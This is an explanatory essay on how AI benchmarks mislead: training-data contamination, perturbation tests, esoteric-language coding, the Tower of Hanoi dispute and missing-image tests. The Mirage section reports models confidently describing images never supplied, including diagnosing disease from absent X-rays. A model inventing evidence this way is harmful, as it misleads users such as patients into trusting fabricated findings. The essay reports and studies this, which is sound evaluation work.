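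Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, used that grader to measure how much extra attempts help. FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a small generator, scored 34.2% with one picture per prompt. When another model picked the best of 32 pictures, the score rose only to 41.6%. Their own system, which checks each requirement separately and then edits the picture or starts again, reached 71.5% with an average of 13.6 pictures and edits. The generator didn't change, so the gain comes from the system as a whole. It may be somewhat inflated, because some of the system's checks come from the same family of vision-language models as GenEval 2's standard grader.

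*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) is the newest and hardest of these tests. It has 801 prompts with strict, checkable requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass needle that points at the setting sun. Grading starts with easy questions, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. For most of the hard questions, a vision-language model marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box round every die, and a program then does the counting. On 117 of these questions, marking the evidence raised the grader's agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%.

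Under the strict score, which requires every hard question to be right, Nano Banana Pro leads the image generators with 23.9%. Seedream 5.0 Pro from ByteDance scores 15.1%, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scores 14.9%, and FLUX.2-dev, which beat Nano Banana Pro on GenEval, scores 3.5%. Even Nano Banana Pro passes only about one in ten prompts on world knowledge or spatial reasoning. Failures are still easy to find, as Marcus expected, though his deadline is more than a year away.

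Hu and colleagues chose the prompts because they are difficult for current models, so the scores don't represent ordinary use. Nano Banana's results on all three tests show how much the choice of prompts matters.

| Test | What the prompts ask for | Who or what graded | Nano Banana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, expanded prompts | One or two objects with a colour, number or position | People | 96.7% |
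| GenEval 2, expanded prompts | Three to ten parts, all correct | People | 32.3% |
| GenOlympiad | Exact quantities, calculations, physical and spatial rules | A program and a vision-language model | 5.5% |

GenOlympiad tests reasoning as well as drawing. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, scored 40.5%, well above every image generator, though its pictures were less attractive than the best of theirs. When another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. Most of the improvement came on prompts where the rewriter could do the reasoning itself. On prompts that require a calculation, the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, but on spatial reasoning it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

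Vatsa, Bharati and Singh argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2026) that scaling up existing designs will not produce real compositionality, partly because the networks' continuous calculations are unsuited to discrete logic. The benefit of outside reasoning fits that view. But OpenAI's image generators also improved without a rewriter, from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5, and it is unclear from the scores alone whether greater scale or a change of design caused the gain.

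## Test questions that leak into training data

Gary Marcus suspected that developers had trained image generators on the published prompts from Scott Alexander's bet. The same suspicion applies to language models, because most of their training text comes from the web, where many benchmarks' questions and answers are public. Such contamination can include close equivalents of test items as well as exact copies, and it can make a score a poor predictor of how a model will do on new questions.

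### How questions reach a model

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists the usual ways test questions get into training data. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts, lessons and worked solutions that discuss the questions. Developers may add collections of questions and answers that resemble a benchmark's, and some may deliberately add test items to climb a leaderboard. *BAITBENCH* (2026) adds another route, through datasets derived from a benchmark, whose questions may not match the originals word for word.

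An exact copy of a test item lets a model answer from memory. A *semantic duplicate* is worded differently but still teaches how to solve the item. For example, an item in MBPP, a benchmark of beginner-level Python tasks, asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any run of a binary string. A training example asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The two have few words in common, but counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the MBPP task into the other one.

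A model can also get practice on the type of task in a test without being trained on any of the test's questions or answers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to do this on a large scale. A small classifier predicts how closely each document resembles the questions in chosen benchmarks, and developers keep only the best-matching 10% of the text. This isn't cheating, since students practise on past exams too, but it makes models with different amounts of practice hard to compare.

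### Why rewording defeats the filters

Developers remove exact copies of test questions by matching strings of words. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched the training documents for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark. Most developers who disclose a method still use a similar one, matching runs of 10 to 20 words.

One GSM8K question, about a man who writes letters to two friends, is 20 words long and so contains eight runs of 13 words. The word "friends" is in all eight, so a filter that looks for matching 13-word runs would miss a copy that changed it to "cousins". A filter that looked for shorter runs would catch this copy, but it would also delete a lot of text that didn't come from the test, and it would still miss a translation.

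In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these filters miss. They studied Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data are public. They searched all the data from its later training stages and a random 1% of the text from its earlier ones, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a network to convert each passage and each benchmark item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each item, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether they were duplicates. They then used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to check the pairs Flash flagged.

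The team found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item and of 75.9% of items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. If only the closest match to each item counts, the shares are about 90% and 28%. False matches probably don't explain these results, even though checking a hundred candidates per item gave the judge many chances to err. In a sample that the team labelled by hand, Flash marked none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs as duplicates. It marked about 5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates, but about 40% of the MBPP candidates were real duplicates. The true shares may be higher, because the judge missed some duplicates and the team didn't search most of the early training text.

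No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The Olmo team had already filtered its data for copies, so the remaining duplicates were bound to be hard to match.

Exact copies had also slipped through. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, was in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. The model's score rose from 18% to 28.4% in the stage before, where the search found no copies in the data, and then to 32.9% in the last stage. The leak therefore probably accounts for less than a third of the total gain.

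Many of the semantic duplicates are arguably not leaks. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems have different statements and share only an algorithm. Recognising a known algorithm in an unfamiliar problem is much of what competitive programmers do, and if a shared algorithm counted as contamination, so would a good textbook that teaches it. The existence of semantic duplicates therefore doesn't show that a score is inflated.

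### What training on duplicates does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by splitting each benchmark in half, training Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and testing it on the original items of both halves. A model that merely memorises answers should improve only on the half whose duplicates it saw, while one that becomes better at reasoning should also improve on a related benchmark.

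The main experiment used MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a language model wrote from logical outlines. To make semantic duplicates, the team had a model write new stories from the same outlines, sometimes changing clues in ways that didn't affect the answer.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 points | +21.3 | −0.6 |
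| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, while the score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, a gain that extends to new items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MBPP's semantic duplicates, however, also raised the score on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped at best, and one version lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 8.9 points.

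The equal gains on both halves of MuSR suggest that the model learned how this kind of puzzle works, so training on the duplicates seems much like ordinary practice. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that similarity alone can't explain the gains, because training on the passages closest to MuSR items left accuracy between 65% and 69%. But they had found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in Olmo 3's data, so even those passages were not very similar to the test items. A better comparison would train the model on new mysteries of the same kind that duplicate none of the test items.

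The training examples also contained worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR. When the solutions came from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, Olmo 3 reached only 81% to 83%. Some of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model's solutions.

A further experiment tested a more realistic rate of duplication. About 40% of the sampled MBPP matches were duplicates, and the sample came from the closest 0.1% of the data, which works out to about four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. The team applied that rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 items. They trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on this mixture. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary examples alone. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher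 on the unseen half.

Olmo 3's gain is the least certain of the three. After five passes it had not improved on unseen items, and part of the later gap came from the comparison model getting worse. The proportion of benchmark-related examples in the experiment's training data was also realistic only for MBPP. One training example in 20 was a MuSR mystery, while the search of Olmo 3's real training data had found none.

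The models in these experiments have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems probably have. The related benchmarks were also weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

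Spiesberger and colleagues regard gains on benchmarks as "confounded (and so partially shallow)" but not illusory, and they warn against reading their work as a debunking of language models. They concede that a model trained on every common task could be very useful even if it generalized poorly, but in that case they want developers to stop claiming that training and test data are separate.

Some developers now check whether training data matches test questions in meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million pairs, using word matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. The same check on the trillions of words in a model's first stage of training would take far more computation.

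### Signs of contamination when the data are secret

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for evidence in a model's behaviour. Some benchmark makers put a unique marker, known as a canary string, in their files. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that researchers can then check whether a model reproduces the marker. A model that can't reproduce it may still have trained on copies of the questions that lacked the marker.

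Reddy and Karmakar took 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, hid one wrong option in each, and asked six models to fill it in. On average the models gave the exact wording 14.2% of the time, which suggests that they had seen some of the questions, although the other options can make a missing one easy to guess. Their main figure, that 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorization, is much weaker evidence because it also counts rough matches and single missing words, which a good reader could often supply from context.

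A more direct method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

Lower scores on the new problems would be weak evidence of leakage if those problems were harder, so the team matched them to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they identified the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than chance. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models too old to have trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

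Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse in almost every size and version. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The team favored the explanation that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. They doubted that the developers of these models had just been more careful with the data, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seemed unlikely that Mistral had kept the data clean for that model alone.

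Even the models with large drops had real ability. Phi-2's GSM8K score, for example, did not come from memorization alone. Its accuracy fell by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

Zhang, Da and colleagues then asked whether leaked questions explained the drops. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so the researchers compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to GSM8K's questions. The two were only moderately correlated (a rank correlation of 0.36). One model with a large drop gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K questions, according to their developers, yet they showed almost no drop. A leak is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score. Developers can also inflate a score by training on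 similar problems, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

Writing so many problems by hand is expensive. GSM-Symbolic uses a cheaper method, which is to change the names and numbers in existing questions.

Another method compares models released before and after a test became public. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, applied it to the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Models released before the exam can't have trained on its questions, while later ones might have. Later models also tend to be better at mathematics, so the team used scores on MATH-500, an older test that predates all the models, to predict how each should do on AIME:

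logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × L

L is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for the rest. The logit of a score is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and using it makes the relation between scores on the two tests roughly linear. A positive γ means the later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

Across 90 models, γ was positive, but a shift at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues find no clear evidence of inflation, though they can't rule out a modest amount.

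A larger shift would also have been hard to interpret. Later models might do unusually well on AIME because their developers had focused on hard mathematics. If later models had seen more MATH-500 questions than earlier ones, γ would be lower, which could hide a real leak. The method also can't detect semantic duplicates that were online before the exam, because models in both groups could have trained on them.

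### Whether rankings survive inflated scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts that benchmarks have serious faults but argues that they can still show which models are better. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) sets out the standard complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming and that results often don't carry over to the real world. He defends benchmarks on the grounds that their rankings of models are much more stable than the scores.

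Researchers had spent years trying to improve their results on the same test images from ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, so many suspected that their scores were inflated. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new test images by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new images, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order.

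Models that scored a point higher on the old images also tended to score more than a point higher on the new ones. If researchers had only been fitting their models to the old test, later gains should have carried over less well. The paper attributes the fall in accuracy to slightly harder images. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

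This evidence applies only partly to language models. In the ImageNot comparison, every design learned from the same images, but developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include far more material relevant to the test than others. On GSM1k, some models' scores fell by up to 8% while others' did not fall at all, a difference large enough to reverse the ranking of models with similar scores.

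Hardt and his co-authors Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner call this kind of practice "training on the test task". They propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them, as a teacher might give the whole class the same past papers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, agree much better after such preparation. The method normally requires a separate training set, but the paper's version adapts each model without one, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training.

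Equal preparation evens out differences in practice, but a model that has memorized the answers keeps its advantage. Outsiders also can't prepare a model this way unless its developer lets them train it. And a reliable ranking is not always enough. A hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use needs to know its real error rate, because even the best model on the market may make too many mistakes.

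### Private and refreshed tests

The surest way to keep exact copies of test questions out of training data is to use questions that nobody has published. *Position* (2025) calls AI competitions the gold standard for evaluation and argues that models should face tasks that are entirely new to them. Benchmark makers can keep their questions private, as Scale AI did with GSM1k, or replace them regularly.

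Test questions are hard to keep secret because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought that developers don't usually train on such questions, but they kept a few problems out of GSM1k in case it leaked. They also promised to release the whole set by June 2025, by which time they expected grade-school mathematics to be too easy to tell new models apart. Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, because an audit like OpenAI's of SWE-bench Verified requires access to the tasks.

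When a test is refreshed, scores may change because the new questions are different. To get an error-free set that matched GSM8K, Scale AI's team started with 2,108 problems and discarded more than 40% of them.

A private test can also leak through its scores. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same hidden questions as a form of contamination, even though no question enters the training data. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on a private test of 500 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 83% by luck. A developer who reports only that version will seem to have made progress.

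Even unpublished questions may have semantic duplicates in the training data, because people who write new problems often reuse familiar ideas without knowing it. Developers can also prepare a model for a private test without seeing its questions. If they know the test consists of school-level word problems, they can train the model on thousands of others. The model may then become reliable on such problems, but a high score would still be weak evidence that it can do other kinds of mathematics.

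## Changing the question or withholding the evidence

Testers who can't inspect a model's training data can still change the test questions. In a *perturbation test*, they change details that should not matter to someone with the skill, such as the names in a word problem, and see whether the model still succeeds. They can also remove evidence the answer depends on, such as the X-ray a question asks about. The model should then decline to answer or do no better than an informed guess.

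A drop in score after a seemingly harmless change suggests that the original score depended partly on the feature that changed. The drop is evidence against a claim that the system can do such tasks in any form, but it doesn't show that the system lacks the skill, since a model that falls from 87% to 79% still solves most of the problems. The cause is also uncertain, because the model may have memorized the original questions, or the change may have made the arithmetic harder or the wording ambiguous.

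Testing people with the same change helps to separate these causes. People also lose marks when a question contains a distracting detail. If their scores fall as far as the model's, the change has probably made the question harder for everyone. The comparison is fair only if people and models get the same instructions and examples, which they did not in the grammar tests that Lampinen repeated.

Passing is not conclusive either, because test makers can check only the changes they think of. Developers can also train for a known format, including the format of a private test.

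### A word problem with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In one example, with its irrelevant clause left out, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

A template replaces the name, the fruit and the two numbers with variables. If Friday's number is x and Saturday's is y, the answer is always 3x + y. Changing Oliver to Amina and the kiwis to pears leaves the answer at 190, while changing 44 and 58 to 31 and 46 makes it 139. The template also sets limits on the numbers. If Oliver had picked half as many kiwis on Sunday as on Friday, for example, x would have to be even to give a whole number.

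For another set of problems, GSM-NoOp, the team added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, the added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
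|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers in a problem lowered the models' scores more than changing the names. They also made some problems harder by adding clauses that affected the answer. With two such clauses, Gemma 2 9B fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

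The results for new names and numbers soon drew a statistical objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared each model's 50 new scores with its score on the original problems as if the original score were exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) argues that the original score is itself an estimate, from only 100 questions, and that the test has to allow for error on both sides. With that allowance, the drops are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede this in an appendix, but only under their critics' assumptions.

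Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized how widely each model's scores varied among the 50 sets. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But a model with a 79% chance of getting each question right would have a standard deviation of about four points on sets of 100 by chance alone, and Gemma's was only three. The spread does show that Gemma got some versions of a problem right and others wrong. The researchers expect that a pupil who understood the mathematics would vary less, but they give no measurements of this.

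Their view still has some support, because 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the new ones. That would be very unlikely if the 25 results were independent, but all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may have been slightly easier. For instance, the new versions had somewhat more three-digit answers, although the team found that Gemma 2 9B could do arithmetic of that size almost perfectly.

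The drops on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be chance, but their meaning depends on whether the added clauses are truly irrelevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't change what the items cost, so the answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A reader might well assume that the donation matters, because school problems seldom include unnecessary numbers. Giving the same problems to pupils would show how much of the drop comes from that assumption.

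The newest models in the study date from September 2024, so these figures are out of date, but others kept citing them. When *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* returned to the question for the leading models of 2026, its author had seen no follow-up work explicitly showing that the failures were gone.

Reddy and Karmakar ran a similar test on six models from 2024 and 2025, using 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o reworded each question and also wrote a version that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the reworded questions and to 54.5% on the indirect ones. Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points on the reworded questions, while GPT-4o gained 8.9. This evidence is weak, partly because any rewording that changed a question's meaning would count as a model's failure. In addition, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the original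 questions, where guessing gives 25%, and a fault in the test set-up is a more likely explanation than a lack of knowledge.

### Familiar problems in obscure programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, made a more drastic change by keeping the problems the same but replacing the language in which models had to answer. The benchmark has 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Models had to solve them in five *esoteric* languages, which were designed to be strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands. Four move a pointer along a row of memory cells or change a cell's number by one, and the other four handle input, output and loops. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning, and a program in the Shakespeare language looks like the script of a play.

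All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can. But on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about 685,000 projects are tagged Python, while 2,028 are tagged Brainfuck and 11 are tagged Shakespeare. Models have therefore had little chance to memorize solutions in these five languages.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. With documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the esoteric languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that figure in Befunge-98, a language whose code is laid out on a grid, with up to five rounds of feedback from the program that runs the code. The problems it solved there were all among the 20 easiest. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

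Sharma and Chopra present this as a test of "genuine reasoning", but changing the language makes the tasks harder as well as less familiar. Brainfuck has no named variables, lists or multiplication command, so a programmer who can sort a list in Python within a minute might need hours to do it in Brainfuck. A fair human comparison would give the manual and the same number of tries to programmers who had never seen the language.

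Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and even some open problems in mathematics. Those results are real, but they don't show how hard it is to write Brainfuck. Better evidence is that models do well on the same problems in less common mainstream languages such as Rust, which have fewer training examples, although Rust, unlike Brainfuck, was designed to be usable. They concede that a firm answer would need an invented language, matched in complexity, whose share of the training data researchers could vary.

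The same group soon showed how much the low scores had depended on the conditions. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run their programs as often as they liked, and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4 now averaged 99.7%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5, the weakest of the six, averaged 11.3%. Three months earlier, in March 2026, the benchmark's website, EsoLang-Bench, had listed 13.8% on Brainfuck as the highest score in any language, even for agents with tools.

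The strongest agents often wrote programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, which was 13 times as long as the first attempt and passed every test. When the researchers banned such generators, Opus went from solving 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both were still poor at writing the language directly, but they could work out its rules well enough to build a generator for it.

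Telling weaker agents about the strategy hardly helped them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when it also had a library of working helper code. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only seven even with the library. The original scores therefore combined three abilities that a better test can separate: knowing how to solve the problem, finding a way to work in a strange language, and writing correct code with few chances to run it. GPT-5.4 could reason outside familiar languages, despite its score of 11.2%.

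### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A similar argument followed *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, and the shortest solution takes

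2^n − 1 moves.

Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The method is the same at every size, so someone who has learned it should be able to solve taller towers, given enough time and care. The models failed to do this. The paper's abstract, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, reports a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain complexity. It also reports that as the puzzles got harder, the models' reasoning effort rose up to a point and then fell, despite "an adequate token budget".

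Critics said that output limits explained the collapse and that some of the puzzles had no solution. The second objection rules out the unsolvable puzzles as evidence, but not the others. The strength of the first depends on the height of the tower. If a model needs ten tokens to write down a move, the full list of moves takes about 10,000 tokens for ten discs and about 330,000 for 15. An output limit could easily explain failures on the tallest towers, but not on short ones.

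Accuracy can also collapse without any limit on output. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.99% of the time and never checks its work. By the same arithmetic as pass^k, it has a 90% chance of completing ten discs without a mistake but less than a 4% chance of completing 15. The score can therefore fall sharply even if the model's error rate per move is the same small number for every puzzle size.

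The Apple team had already replied to the point about limits in the abstract, which says the models cut their reasoning short while they still had tokens left. A model that was simply running out of room shouldn't do that, although it might give up early because it has worked out that the full list won't fit. Marcus collected the rebuttals and answered them. One was that everyone already knew these models generalize poorly. He agreed, and asked why people then expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence. Willison thought the paper had received more attention than it deserved. He cared whether the models were useful, which didn't depend on their solving the Tower of Hanoi, and said they become more interesting when they can use tools.

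Marcus and Willison were assessing different claims. A model that can't write out 32,767 correct moves can't dependably carry out a long procedure unaided, which matters to anyone who wants it to work unsupervised. It may still know the method, which a tester can check by asking it for a short program that prints the moves and then running the program. A working program wouldn't show that the model could execute the moves itself, just as Opus 4.6's Python generators didn't make it good at writing Brainfuck by hand.

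### Questions about images that aren't there

Researchers used the missing-evidence experiment on language benchmarks before they applied it to the latest image models. In one common type of item, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Classifiers given only the second sentence still did much better than chance, because the item writers had left clues in it. For example, they often used "not" or "nobody" in sentences meant to contradict the first.

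Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested models that accept both text and images. They first asked 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without attaching an image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers often add to such questions, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a *mirage* because it treats missing material as if it were present, and they distinguish it from a hallucination, which adds false details to real material.

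The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image that it never received, 200 times for each kind. It often gave a normal result or declined to diagnose, but overall it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

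The team then removed the images from six established benchmarks, three medical and three general. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) kept, on average, 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

These shares exaggerate the problem somewhat because they include lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 75% with the images would score about 50% by guessing without them, keeping two-thirds of its score without finding any clue in the text. Asadi and colleagues also say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than what the images added, but the counts they give for three of the benchmarks don't quite support this. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% on MicroVQA without images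 and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than its score without them.

| Benchmark and score from guessing | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, university subjects (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medicine (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
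| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA, microscopy (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

Even so, every score without images is well above guessing. Some of the excess is legitimate, since a patient's history can make one diagnosis much more likely than another, and some may come from contamination. MMMU-Pro tried to remove questions that a model could answer from the text alone, but models still got almost half of the remaining questions right without the images.

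Asadi and colleagues tested how many clues the text of a benchmark can contain by training a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays. The model never received an X-ray. On questions held back from its training, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. The result is little evidence of medical skill, because the model had trained on so many questions from the same source, but it does show that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray.

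These results don't prove that a model ignores an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim models never use images. A person might guess an answer from the wording and still look at the picture to make sure. But benchmark scores can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that ignores it. Reading the models' explanations doesn't help much either, because an explanation based on an invented image looks like one based on a real image.

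The way testers withhold the image also affects the score. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when it got the question with no comment. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the comment in 23 subjects and lower in five. Benchmark makers often tell models to guess when looking for questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model that behaves as if it has an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. They haven't identified the mechanism, and the instruction may just make the model more cautious.

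### Cleaning the benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues propose a fix called B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first answers every question without images. The testers then delete any question that at least one model got right, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images included. This removed about three-quarters of the questions on the three benchmarks in the table.

Many of the deleted questions were probably sound. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8^3), so luck alone could remove nearly half of a perfect benchmark. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because they include those where the text points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing on an ordinary set of five-option questions. Selecting questions by past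 results distorted this score, as it did when Alexander retested only the questions that GPT-2 had got wrong.

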